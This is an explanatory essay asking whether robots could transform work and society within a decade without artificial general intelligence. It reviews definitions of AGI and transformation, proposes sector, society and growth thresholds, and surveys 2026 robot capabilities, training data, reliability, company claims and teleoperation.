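# Could robots transform society within a decade without artificial general intelligence?

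## What counts as a transformation, and what counts as general AI

Robots are machines that sense and act in the physical world. Factories have used them for decades, mostly as fixed arms that repeat one movement. Engineers now also build robots that learn tasks from examples and follow spoken instructions. Some writers expect these robots to transform work and society within about ten years, whether or not anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is roughly AI that can do the full range of human mental work. Others think such large, rapid change would require AGI, either to control the robots or to do the planning and engineering behind them.

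In *What “Safe Robot” Means*, Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) imagine a public care home in 2036. Humanoids, robots shaped roughly like people, carry food from the kitchen, restock cupboards, collect soiled laundry and make beds when residents ask. The staff, who used to rush along the corridors with bedpans, now have time to sit and talk. If a whole country looked like this in ten years, robots would do most of the carrying and cleaning in its care homes, hotels and warehouses, and most of its taxis would have no driver. Its doctors, teachers and civil servants would still go to work, and its economy would grow slightly faster than before.

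A former taxi driver would probably call that a transformed society, while an economist who looked only at the growth figures might not. To judge whether the change required AGI, we would first need to know what was controlling the robots, since a machine that can make any bed in any room on request may already be controlled by a fairly general intelligence.

People also disagree about whether ten years is long enough. *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (Newman, 2026) reports that many people in San Francisco expect humanoids to take over all physical labour soon, including building more humanoids. Jie Tan, a director of robotics at Google DeepMind quoted by Rachman and colleagues, says that three years ago he would have thought robots in daily life were probably more than a lifetime away. He now says five to ten years. ChinaTalk's *Robots Still Suck*, a November 2026 report from the leading academic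 conference on robot learning, calls generalised robotics "still a long way off". Evidence can eventually settle this dispute, but not what "transform" and "general" mean.

### Robots and narrow robotics

The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, in which artificial workers rebel. Čapek took it from a Czech term for forced labour. Most real robots do routine work. Rachman and colleagues count around 5 million industrial robots in use, typically single-purpose machines that repeatedly spray-paint cars or assemble circuit boards.

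Narrow robotics means machines that sense and act in the physical world on a limited set of tasks, programmed or learned, without general AI. Examples include a painting arm with a fixed program, a driverless taxi, and a warehouse arm that a company trained on thousands of demonstrations. A robot with forty household skills is still narrow if someone has to retrain it before it can do another. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, uses the term "physical AGI" for a far more capable system, one that solves unfamiliar real-world problems across many domains about as well as capable humans do, with no redesign for each task.

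This boundary became harder to draw during 2026. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks an index of robot-control systems in which large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots, rank first and second, ahead of every dedicated robot controller. The same model can write software and move a robot arm. Whether the arm then counts as narrow robotics depends on whether the model is AGI, and there is no agreement on that.

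### What people mean by AGI

*Myth* (2026), by RethinkX, a think tank that forecasts technological disruption, argues that machines will disrupt labour even if none of them ever has "fully sapient, human-like general intelligence". If AGI means sapience, it is easy to accept that robots can do without it, because tasks such as folding a towel don't require it. But RethinkX also expects machines to outdo people at almost every kind of work, and at lower cost, by the 2040s. Many people would call such machines AGI, and would take this as a prediction that AGI is coming.

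Most technical definitions of general AI leave consciousness out. In an influential scheme summarised in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers proposed in 2023 judging a system only by how well it performs and how wide a range of tasks it can do. Physical skill makes a system more general under that scheme but isn't required. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Hein and colleagues, 2025) requires the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which it breaks down using a psychological theory of human abilities. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) points out that a system could do very well on this kind of test with no motor control at all. It also notes that narrow AI for a few valuable tasks might have a huge economic impact without coming anywhere near AGI.

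Whether a system counts as AGI depends on the definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tests the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It compares evidence from 2024 and 2025 with five families of definition. The claim met only the definitions based on task performance. It failed three other families, and the result for the economic family was inconclusive because that family requires evidence that machines are replacing labour. Forecasts also depend on wording. In expert surveys that the paper cites, the median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers is 2047, but full automation of labour does not reach a 50% chance until 2116. It is hard to see why employers would keep hiring people for 69 years after machines could do every task better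 for less money. Those surveys predate the latest models. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, was saying that AGI had arrived.

For a question about work, AGI is best defined economically, as AI that can do the cognitive work humans do at a competitive cost. Cost matters because a system that could replace an accountant for ten times an accountant's pay would displace very few accountants. The definition also somewhat weakens RethinkX's argument, which relies on a collection of narrow systems rather than a single mind. If a thousand specialised systems together covered all cognitive work, the economic effect would be much the same as that of one general system, and it would be odd to call the result a transformation without AGI.

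*The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 5*, a 2026 essay on automating heavy industry, defines AGI similarly, as a system that can automate essentially all remote work. The essay notes that people can already drive vehicles, operate factories and even perform surgery remotely. An AI that matched remote workers at everything would have to be good at these jobs too, so AGI in this sense includes competent robot control. But robots might become competent at a wide range of physical work while AI still fell short on much cognitive work, and the case for transformation by narrow robotics depends on that possibility.

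### How large a change

In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined AI as "transformative" if it brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this definition depends only on effects, it can apply to any kind of AI and doesn't require a definition of general intelligence.

*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) argues that the term "transformative AI" is too loose and splits it into three levels. All three require "practically irreversible" change, which no group could undo even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. Narrowly transformative AI changes one domain in this way, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. Transformative AI changes most important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. Radically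 transformative AI also shifts the basic measures of human progress and well-being, on the scale of the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think that even the radical level could come without fully human-level intelligence. But the route they describe involves systems that perform most economically relevant tasks, either as many separate services or as one intelligence. Such systems would come close to meeting the economic definition of AGI. Narrow machines could more easily reach the two lower levels. None of the levels has a time limit, though, so electricity belongs in the middle one regardless of how long it took to spread.

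*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) defines explosive growth as growth of more than 30% a year in gross world product, the combined output of all the world's economies. This has become the usual threshold for the extreme case. World output now grows at about 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years, while at 30% it would double in under three. Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra uses a similar figure, 20 to 30% a year, in her definition of transformative AI. These thresholds are very high compared with past growth. Output per head in the leading economies has grown by about 2% a year for some 150 years, and electric light, the car and the computer all arrived in that period without bringing growth anywhere near 20%.

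Three more modest thresholds fit a ten-year question better. They are working yardsticks with round numbers, and other cut-offs would be defensible.

A country crosses the sector threshold when machines take over most of the work of one large occupation or industry within ten years. For example, a country would cross it if people drove nearly all of its lorries in 2026 and machines drove most of them in 2036. RethinkX's favourite precedent is the working horse, which it says went from the vast majority of road travel to a tiny fraction in fifteen years. That change meets the threshold only if most of it happened within a ten-year span.

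The threshold for transforming society is that robots do a fifth or more of a country's paid work within ten years. In a country with 30 million workers, that is the work of 6 million people. Automating driving alone would not be enough, so robots would also have to take on much of the cleaning, warehouse, kitchen and factory work in the same decade. Those 6 million people would not necessarily become unemployed. In the care home of 2036, for example, the staff keep their jobs and spend the hours that robots free up on other tasks.

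The growth threshold is met if world output doubles in eight years or less, which requires growth of about 9% a year. At the present rate, output would rise by about 27% in eight years. China's output per head grew by about 7% a year during its boom between 2000 and 2016, and world output would have to grow faster than that. The imagined country with the care homes crosses the sector threshold with its taxis alone and may cross the society threshold, but it barely affects world output.

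### Whether output is the right thing to measure

Some AI forecasters argue that output growth is a poor measure of how much has changed, chiefly because new abilities raise output only after firms have bought the machines and reorganised around them. The steam engine, the electric dynamo and the computer all required costly restructuring, and economists who study such technologies find that they can depress output at first. Power can shift before output grows. By 1700 European states ruled most of the Americas and held ports and forts along the coasts of Africa and Asia, yet world output was still roughly on the path it had followed since antiquity, and growth did not speed up much until around 1850. These forecasters worry most about the point after which people can no longer steer AI, and they see no reason why the abilities that lead there should be the same ones that raise output, or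 should arrive at the same time.

Other forecasters still expect growth to speed up first. They argue that AI products will go from idea to market far faster than earlier inventions did, which leaves time for the economy to accelerate before anything irreversible happens. The conquests are good evidence that power can shift before output does, but they took about two centuries, so they are no evidence that such a shift happens within a decade.

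Recorded output can also understate the effect of robots, because national accounts leave out unpaid housework and most family care. A robot that took over both might change a household's life while adding little to recorded output beyond its own price. The sector and society thresholds count work instead of output, so they can be met before growth appears. But they cover only paid work, and they would not capture a change in how countries fight wars.

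### Two readings of "without AGI"

Taken as a forecast, the question is what robots will have done by 2036 if general AI does not arrive, and the answer depends heavily on why it does not. Progress in machine learning might stall, or governments might halt it. Either would probably hold robots back too, because the same models can now control them. Or AI might fall just short of general, able to do nearly all cognitive work but too expensive or unreliable for the rest. Robot makers would then have almost all the help that AGI could give them, so a forecast that assumes stalled or halted progress would be of little use in this case, and vice versa.

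The alternative is to ask how much of the change robotics would cause by itself, whatever AI does in offices and laboratories. In the care home, this would mean counting the robots that carry the trays but not the language model that might write the rotas and medical notes. Suppose machines take over a fifth of a country's paid work in ten years, and three quarters of that is desk work. The country has crossed the society threshold, but robots do only a twentieth of its paid work, which would not have been enough alone. The two effects can't be separated completely, because AI that does engineering also speeds up the design of robots. Still, this may be the only version of the question that has an answer. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* predicts that physical work will be automated later and more slowly than cognitive work, and if that order holds, there will never be a world with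 many capable robots but no AGI.

Events in late 2026 give this second reading more weight. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that researches online, analyses scientific data and builds websites. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested nine leading language models on controlling a simulated humanoid. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* reports that all nine steered it through a warehouse, but none put any laundry into the washing machine. The gap may not last, since relative capabilities in Playground's index of robot control rose more than ninefold in three months, but for now AI is changing desk work well ahead of manual work.

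## What robots can do in 2026 and where they fail

The robots in the imagined care home of 2036 carry trays, restock cupboards and make beds. In 2026 robots already carry supplies around hospitals, and robot arms in warehouses do work similar to restocking. But humanoids still often fail when they try to make a bed in an unfamiliar room. These jobs differ mainly in how much they vary from one time to the next, and engineers have three ways to handle that variation.

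### Scripts, pickers and foundation models

Engineers remove variation from a scripted arm's task. They bolt the arm down, make sure every part arrives in the same position, and store a sequence of positions for the arm to move through. The controller replays the sequence each time a part arrives, using sensors in the arm's joints to keep it on its path. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a report for the research institute Epoch AI, gives the example of an arm that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times. If a frame arrived five centimetres out of place, a purely scripted arm would weld the wrong spot.

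Purpose-built robots that use learned models can handle varied objects, but each does only one job. In a typical warehouse picker, cameras photograph a bin of mixed goods, a trained model finds places where the gripper could hold an item, and ordinary software plans a path to the best one. Sensors then check that the gripper has lifted the item. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm that moves goods in and out of storage compartments, has to adjust its grip for items as different as books and bags of sweets. It calls a person when it can't manage an item.

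Engineers hope that robot foundation models, which are trained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks, will let the job vary too. The most common design is the vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes in camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink" and outputs commands that move the robot. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats these commands as a special type of language, and methods from chatbots carry over to them.

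Training often starts from a model that has already learned from text and images on the web, so it can tell a cup from a bowl before any training on robot data. Developers then add recordings of robots at work, mostly made by having people control the robots remotely. The San Francisco company Physical Intelligence combined web data, open robot datasets and its own recordings from eight different robots to train its first model, π0.

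A trained robot model usually still needs adapting to each job. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes the usual loop, in which developers record demonstrations of the task, train the model further on them, test it on the robot, and use the failures to decide what to record next. Failures can be as specific as a garment that is inside out or an ingredient that won't stay in the scoop. One customer, the robot maker Almond, spent four days on this loop to get its robot to smooth the edges of spacers used in the same robot.

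Google's RT-2, an early VLA, wrote its movement commands as tokens, the units in which chatbots produce text. According to *Spa-Bench* (2026), many later models attach a second network that generates a short stretch of continuous movement at once. In *CLIFT* (2026), which adapts a Google model to a humanoid made by the Chinese firm Unitree, each stretch lasts 1.6 seconds. It contains target angles for the arm and hand joints, plus a walking speed and a direction to face. A separate controller turns these into commands for every joint and keeps the robot upright. Then the model takes in new images and plans the next stretch.

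Figure's Helix 02 controls a humanoid robot with three neural networks, according to The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty*. One interprets instructions and makes plans, another turns sensor readings into joint commands 200 times a second, and a small one corrects the robot's balance 1,000 times a second. Figure says the small network replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

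There is decent evidence that broad training helps. Rivière and Denain cite a comparison by the Toyota Research Institute, which ran 1,800 attempts on real robots and 47,000 in simulation. On nearly all the tasks, a pretrained model adapted to them matched or beat models trained from scratch for a single task. But most manipulation jobs that robots do commercially are simple enough for purpose-built systems, so the value of foundation models in commercial work is still unproven.

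### Too little data about movement

Developers could train language models on text that people had already put online, but nobody had built up a similar store of robot movements. *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* compares the roughly 15 trillion tokens behind one large language model with about a million episodes in the largest robot datasets. An episode records a whole task, so it holds far more information than a token. But even if each episode were worth 10,000 tokens, an illustrative figure, the language model would still have 1,500 times as much data.

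Simulation gives developers cheap practice data, but simulators often fail to reproduce the messiness of real environments, and developers need real data to calibrate them. Some companies now record people instead. Bai (2026) reports in *Il robot che ha piegato 200 scatole di fila senza sbagliare una* that Generalist AI, which builds robot models, gathered more than half a million hours of data from people handling objects while wearing recording devices. Figure collects video of everyday activities through a phone app and wearable cameras. Леви's *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, a Russian newspaper column, puts the company's rate at about 35 minutes of new video every second. That is about 50,000 hours a day, enough to match Generalist's half-million hours in ten days.

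So data may not stay scarce for long. Its quality is harder to judge, because video of a hand doesn't record how hard the fingers press, and robot hands differ from human hands. But the missing sense of touch may matter less than it seems. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of robot challenges says he expected tasks such as turning a key to require force sensors. Physical Intelligence's robots did them using only cameras, after people had demonstrated each task hundreds of times.

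### What Epoch AI found in February 2026

Rivière and Denain rated robots on 14 tasks. They considered only robots that act without human control, which excludes most industrial robots. For each task, they judged the best robot, whatever its shape.

| Stage | What robots have shown | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research | Only fragments of the task | Assembling flat-pack furniture; cooking simple meals |
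| Significant limits in lab | Separate skills, under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out rubbish |
| Validated in lab | Most of the required skills, with reasonable reliability in controlled settings | Sorting packages; folding laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot deployment | Real use in limited areas or conditions | Carrying a person through a building; delivering food |
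| Production deployment | Commercial use with proven value | Picking and placing varied goods; underwater inspection |

Ten of the 14 tasks fell into the three laboratory stages. Warehouse picking was the clearest success among tasks that involve handling objects. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that picking systems succeed more than 99% of the time, possibly 99.9%. Vulcan works at close to human speed. Stretch, a Boston Dynamics robot that unloads heavy boxes from containers, appears to be faster than people, though an employee has to bring it to the right spot.

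Robots were less advanced at sorting packages. In an hour of unedited video, a Figure humanoid correctly handled about 95% of packages on a conveyor belt, at a quarter of a human worker's speed.

Towel folding shows how much uniformity helps robots. DYNA Robotics reported folding more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, with 99% of them up to standard. Success rates are lower for household laundry, which is more varied. Physical Intelligence reported 95% success on T-shirts and shorts but 75% on harder items such as jeans. Its robots also took about twenty times as long as a person to fold a T-shirt that started inside out.

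Furniture assembly looked much further off. In the best demonstration, a robot at Berkeley positioned planks of a single type while a person did all the screwing, and the last plank had special handles. In cooking, robots had grilled meat, made an omelette and put together a peanut butter sandwich, but people had often prepared the ingredients first. No general robot had made pasta or a salad, and none had learned a new recipe from a few demonstrations by building on recipes it could already make. Some cooking mistakes, such as burning an onion, also can't be undone, whereas a robot that drops a towel can pick it up again.

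Robots have only been shown to do some kinds of cable work. In one experiment, a robot inserted four types of rigid connector with 100% success, but slowly, at 27 seconds each. The Chinese battery maker CATL says its humanoids plug connectors on flexible cables into battery packs at human speed and with 99% reliability, a hard task because the cables twist and sag. But nobody had attempted the full task that Rivière and Denain set: connecting several kinds of cable inside a cramped PC case and then booting the machine. A robot that does well at an open workstation may be of little use to a technician making repairs in tight spaces.

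### Why robots learned to get around first

All three navigation tasks were in real use, at least in pilots. Wheeled robots and drones were delivering food in parts of several cities, autonomous wheelchairs were taking passengers between floors at Narita Airport in Japan, and small submarines were inspecting pipes and cables. Thousands of driverless trucks were working in remote mines, and driverless taxis were spreading.

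Much of this lead exists because position errors matter less when a robot is moving around than when it is handling objects. A robot can cross a room 10 centimetres off course and still get to the other side, but if it reaches for a glass with the same error, it knocks the glass over or misses it.

Manipulation also involves contact, which a moving vehicle mostly avoids. The glass slips if a robot grips it too lightly and breaks if the robot grips too hard. Cloth and cables change shape when a robot touches them, so each movement changes what the robot has to do next.

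These differences also affect training. Developers can simulate a robot driving around obstacles fairly accurately, and what the robot learns in simulation usually works in the real world. Friction, soft objects and the small slips of a grasp are much harder to simulate. So in the care home, carrying a tray along the corridor should be easier than setting it down on a crowded bedside table.

### Why transfer matters more than speed

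Robots in Epoch's assessment were typically three to ten times slower than people, but working longer hours makes up for part of that. In a 20-hour day, a robot at a third of human speed does nearly seven hours' worth of a person's work, close to a full shift. At a tenth of human speed, it does two hours' worth, which would pay only if the robot were very cheap. Speed matters less in a home, where the laundry can take all afternoon while people are out.

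It's much harder to compensate for a lack of transfer, the ability to handle new objects, places or tasks without extensive retraining. Rivière and Denain consider this lack the main bottleneck. Someone who buys a new duvet, for example, doesn't want to retrain the robot that makes the bed. A robot that can do only one task in one place also has to compete with ordinary automation, which is often faster and more reliable at that task.

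Factories can sometimes do without transfer because they can rearrange the work around the machine. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* describes a 2025 pilot at BMW's plant in South Carolina, in which a Figure humanoid placed more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding over about 1,250 hours. The robot did the same job throughout, at roughly 72 parts an hour, and BMW added safety barriers and partitions. Such a robot could help bring one industry to the sector threshold. To do a fifth of a country's paid work, robots would probably also need to cope with kitchens, hotel rooms and building sites that nobody has rearranged for them.

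### Twenty steps in a row

Most useful jobs have many steps, so small error rates add up quickly. If a robot succeeds at each step with probability *p*, and failures are independent, its chance of finishing a 20-step job without an error is *p*²⁰. That chance is about 82% when *p* is 99% and about 36% when *p* is 95%. To reach 98%, the robot would need to succeed at each step 99.9% of the time.

A robot can complete many more jobs if it can recover from its mistakes. Suppose a robot with a 95% chance of success at each step detects every failure and gets one more try, again with a 95% chance. It then fails only one step in 400, on average, and completes a 20-step job about 95% of the time. If it detects only half of its failures, it completes the job about 59% of the time. Better failure detection can therefore help as much as better hands when a step can be retried, though it does little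 if the robot has broken a glass.

Companies have started to work on detecting failures. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a model that monitors live video for failures during a task, where earlier versions used still images. The AI company Anthropic tested general language models as supervisors that judge a VLA's proposed movements. The combination usually did worse than the VLA alone, though the best supervisors closed most of the gap. The strongest language models did help on tasks that the VLA couldn't do by itself. This modest result suggests that progress in general AI could help robots correct errors as well as plan.

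A person can also step in when a robot fails. Vulcan is useful despite some failures because it calls for help, and one warehouse worker can help many robot arms. Members of a household with one robot would have to help it themselves or pay someone else to.

### What has changed since February

Companies have reported large gains on several of these problems in 2026. Nearly all the figures below come from the companies themselves, which also chose the tasks.

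Reliability improved first. In April, Generalist AI said that its GEN-1 model averaged 99% success on a set of fairly simple tasks, compared with 64% for the previous version and 19% for a model without broad training. In one demonstration, the robot folded more than 200 boxes in a row. Warehouse picking became a business at 99% success, so this result matters if it holds outside the company's own tests. Bai reports that GEN-1 needed only about an hour of robot data for each task, which is little enough that small factories might be willing to collect it.

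The best evidence on how robots perform in unfamiliar places comes from Figure's test of Helix 2.5 in 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area in September. The robot had to tidy a living room, fold towels or make a bed. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) describes unusually strict rules. Figure had collected no data in the homes and had excluded the test objects from task training. It gave no partial credit and counted a run as a failure if a person stepped in for safety. To tidy the living room, the robot had to put all 13 to 15 toys in a basket, with at most a minute per toy.

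Figure's robot completed 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%. An otherwise identical model that wasn't trained on Figure's human video completed about 9%. This is clear progress since February, when Rivière and Denain had seen no sign that Figure's tidying worked in new places. The score is also better than it looks, because a robot that handled each toy correctly 96% of the time would clear a room of 15 toys in only 54% of attempts. Still, a robot that leaves nearly half its jobs unfinished isn't reliable enough to work as a cleaner. Figure had also trained the robot for these three chores elsewhere, so the test gives little evidence of how it would do on a chore it hadn't been trained for.

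Claims about new tasks are the most disputed. Physical Intelligence's π0.7, released in April, put a sweet potato into an air fryer, although the company found only two episodes in its own data of a robot closing one. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* points out that an open dataset in the training mix also shows a robot arm opening an air fryer and putting a bottle inside, which is nearly the same task. The company replies that recombining familiar pieces is what generalisation means. That is reasonable, but it leaves unclear how far the skill extends. Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026) reports that the robot succeeded 5% of the time without guidance and 95% with step-by-step instructions. It couldn't make toast from a single command.

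In August, Generalist AI introduced GEN-1.5, which can attempt a new task after one demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds, with no retraining. The company's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports 59% average success on ten tasks, rising to 83% after training on five minutes of data for each. The tasks were short and simple, such as twisting the lid off a jar. The Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻's *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展* describes a test in which researchers taught a robot to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush, then replaced the brush with a banana. The robot swept with the banana. When they gave it a dustpan, it pushed the blocks on with its other hand and tipped them into the bowl. A few seconds of video can't teach a robot to grasp, so the robot must mostly be using the demonstration to choose among skills it already has.

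Transferring skills between robot bodies has also become easier. Physical Intelligence says π0.7 folded T-shirts with 80% success on an industrial arm for which it had no folding data, about as well as experienced human operators on their first try with that arm. Parada (2026) reports in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, released in July, typically needs fewer than 200 examples to adapt to a new two-armed robot.

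Robots' hands are still a weakness. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives success rates from DeepMind's own charts. The humanoid picked things up from a shelf 76% of the time and from the floor 46% of the time. With five-fingered hands, it unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of attempts but screwed one in only 36% of the time. It tied a rubbish bag in 44% of attempts. In February, Rivière and Denain had found no robot that could close a rubbish bag, which was a step in one of their tasks. None of these results involves assembling furniture or cooking a full meal.

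Independent tests are few, and most give lower success rates. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reported in April that robots failed about 88% of household tasks in Stanford's AI Index. Figure's 56% is consistent with that result because Figure picked three chores and trained for them, but the AI Index figure is probably a better guide to how a robot would handle a chore its maker hadn't picked.

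Better tests take money and labor, because someone has to own the robots and put every object back after each attempt. RoboArena, a community project, divides the work among volunteers, who compare pairs of robot models, and ranks the models as in a chess league. However, *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams that signed up as evaluators often left their assigned comparisons unfinished.

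The most general models still have little commercial use. In October, Physical Intelligence opened its latest models to outside developers and showed them working in many businesses, including on a wheel loader that filled a dump truck in Utah with nobody in the cab. Two weeks later, *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026) reported that the company was in talks to raise money at a valuation of about $20 billion and still had no revenue. Physical Intelligence says that construction, surgery and warehouse work each take "an entire company" to automate. It hopes a shared model will spare those companies from solving the whole problem from scratch.

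## Whether wider physical work needs general intelligence

Robots that only fold towels could change the laundry trade, but machines would have to handle far more varied tasks to do a fifth of a country's paid work. Some people expect engineers to automate those tasks one by one. Others think there are so many tasks, and they differ so much, that only a general AI could cover them.

### Automating one task at a time

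RethinkX argues that work can be automated piecemeal. An employer needs only machines that can do the particular tasks it pays a cleaner to do, not a machine with all of a cleaner's abilities. RethinkX cites AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, as proof that narrow systems can reach a very high standard. AlphaFold solved a 50-year-old problem and earned its creators a Nobel Prize in 2024, but it can't do anything else. Chess and Go programs beat every human player and are just as limited.

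These examples show that a machine can excel without being general. They are weaker evidence about robots, because none of these programs has to move anything and each has a clear measure of success. A hotel cleaner also has to deal with surprises that no task list covers, such as a passport under a pillow or a guest still asleep in the bed. But a hotel could keep one person on each floor to handle these, so robots might still do most of the work.

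Teaching robots thousands of separate tasks may also take less work than it sounds. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes training robots on everyday jobs such as washing a greasy pan, most of which took under nine hours of data each. At nine hours per task, 10,000 tasks would take 90,000 hours of data, which a thousand operators could record in a few weeks. But the robots succeeded only 52% of the time on average, and making them reliable would probably take much more data and practice.

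Some AI forecasters argue, by analogy with the industrial revolution, that work can be automated piecemeal. Engines took over most heavy work from people and animals, even though nobody built a single machine that could make every movement a muscle can. Engineers put engines into pumps, looms and locomotives, each designed for its own job. If mental work goes the same way, many specialised programs could take it over without any of them being AGI.

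Other forecasters accept that this could work in principle but expect AGI to arrive first. Automating everything, including the design and construction of factories, requires so many difficult intellectual tasks that one general AI might be easier to build than thousands of narrow ones. These forecasters also distinguish between automating physical and mental work. Software that does part of a programmer's job can help build the next AI, whereas a pump doesn't help anyone design a better pump. Developers might therefore reach AGI after automating only the jobs involved in AI research, before most of the economy is automated. There is some support for this in Binder (2026), *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, which notes that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code.

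Another weakness of the analogy is that engines took over work that needed force and repetition but left people much of the varied handwork. A powered sewing machine, for example, drives the needle while a person guides the cloth. Robots would now have to do that handwork. Still, the engine was a fairly general component, since similar engines could drive lorries, tractors and tanks. A robot foundation model might likewise be a common component of many specialised machines.

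### From general AI to robots, and back

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues that general AI would bring capable robots with it. He defines AGI in economic terms and says current systems are not close to meeting that definition. An AI that met it could do every remote job, including mechanical engineering and animation. He argues that these jobs require spatial reasoning, physical prediction, real-time control and continual learning, the same skills needed to run a robot.

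Binder doesn't think the robots' bodies would have to be especially good. Amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. A factory could also mount a drill on a robot's arm, so the robot wouldn't need fingers to hold it.

Binder's conclusion is true almost by definition if "every remote job" includes steering a robot from a distance. The argument is weaker if the phrase covers only today's desk jobs, because an animator can spend an hour on one second of movement, whereas a robot has a fraction of a second to tighten its grip on a slipping glass. A general AI could probably train a fast controller to do this, as human engineers do now, but it would need time and robot data. Capable robots would therefore probably follow general AI after a delay that is hard to estimate.

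Even if any AGI could do a wide range of physical work, that wouldn't show that such work requires AGI. Robots might learn a great deal of it without AGI's other abilities, just as people can learn to tie knots without a surgeon's training.

How much general intelligence a robot needs depends on the job. Making hotel beds takes far less than running a household. In the interview *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, published by Patel, Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, describes the household robot he ultimately wants. Its owner would ask for dinner at six and laundry on Saturdays, and tell it to check every Monday what to buy. The robot would then carry on for six months or a year. If the owner wanted an unfamiliar salad, it would find out how to make one and buy the ingredients. A machine that could do all this could probably do much of an office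 assistant's job too.

Robots can already get some common sense from language models. The Decoder reports that π0.7, Physical Intelligence's model from April, combines an open Google language model with a smaller network that generates movements. The language model has 4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, and the smaller network has 860 million. Nobody would call a language model of that size AGI. But general knowledge alone isn't enough. When Physical Intelligence adapted a standard vision-language model to its everyday tasks, without the company's earlier training on robot data, the model completed none of them.

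In Invest Like the Best's *Sergey Levine* (2026), Levine argues that generality can make robotics easier, because models trained across many robots and tasks may scale better than narrow specialists. The best evidence comes from Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), which compares a general model with specialists that had each practised a single task. The general model matched the specialists' success rates at folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes, and was sometimes faster. However, it was trained partly on data from the specialists' practice, so the company had to build the specialists first.

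### How much of the dispute is about words

RethinkX says the disruption depends on whether machines can do the tasks, not on whether they are conscious or generally intelligent. Yet its own forecast includes AGI under two definitions. It expects machines in the 2040s to outdo people at almost everything, so they would easily meet Binder's definition. They would also meet the definition in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), a forecasting contest essay that requires AGI to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less.

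The two sides still disagree about what happens before then. In *Teleoperation*, an essay for RethinkX, Dorr expects that for perhaps a decade before the 2040s, robots will spread through hundreds of industries as fast as factories can build them, while people still handle the hardest tasks. The contest essay describes AI at such a stage as "cheap but uneven". Whether such machines could do a fifth of a country's paid work is an empirical question that a definition of AGI can't answer.

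### A human mind in a robot body

Teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot from a distance, partly tests whether general intelligence is all that robots lack. The operator supplies that intelligence, so any remaining failure must have another cause. If nothing else were missing, companies could already hire remote workers where wages are low to run robots in hotels and kitchens, but hardly any do.

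Some sceptics of rapid automation infer that robots' bodies are the obstacle. Human bodies repair themselves, last for decades, use little energy and have sensors all over. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who has debated the point with them, agrees that human-level AI couldn't do human-level physical labour with existing robots, and assumes it would need cheap, human-like bodies.

Binder instead argues that remote control has been worthwhile only where a person couldn't be present. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and they have also built underwater structures and performed surgery from a distance. These uses show that a machine under competent control can do skilled work. Elsewhere, an employer would be paying for both an operator and a robot to do what one person could do.

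A rough calculation shows how both explanations could be right. Suppose a robot costs $30,000, a price Binder uses, and lasts 6,000 working hours, which comes to $5 an hour. If its operator earns $1 an hour and works as fast as someone on the spot, an hour's worth of work costs $6. At a third of that speed, the same work costs $18. Replacing the operator with a free AI that worked no faster would lower that only to $15, so in this example speed matters much more than the operator's wage.

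Teleoperation is slow partly because of the link between operator and robot. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who says operators usually can't feel the force at the robot's wrists and can do little more with its fingers than open and close them. Holson guesses that they can place things to within one to three centimetres. An AI could remove some of these limits by controlling every finger joint directly, but it still couldn't feel anything the hand has no sensors to detect. We therefore can't tell from the rarity of teleoperation how much of the problem is due to the robot's body and how much to the link.

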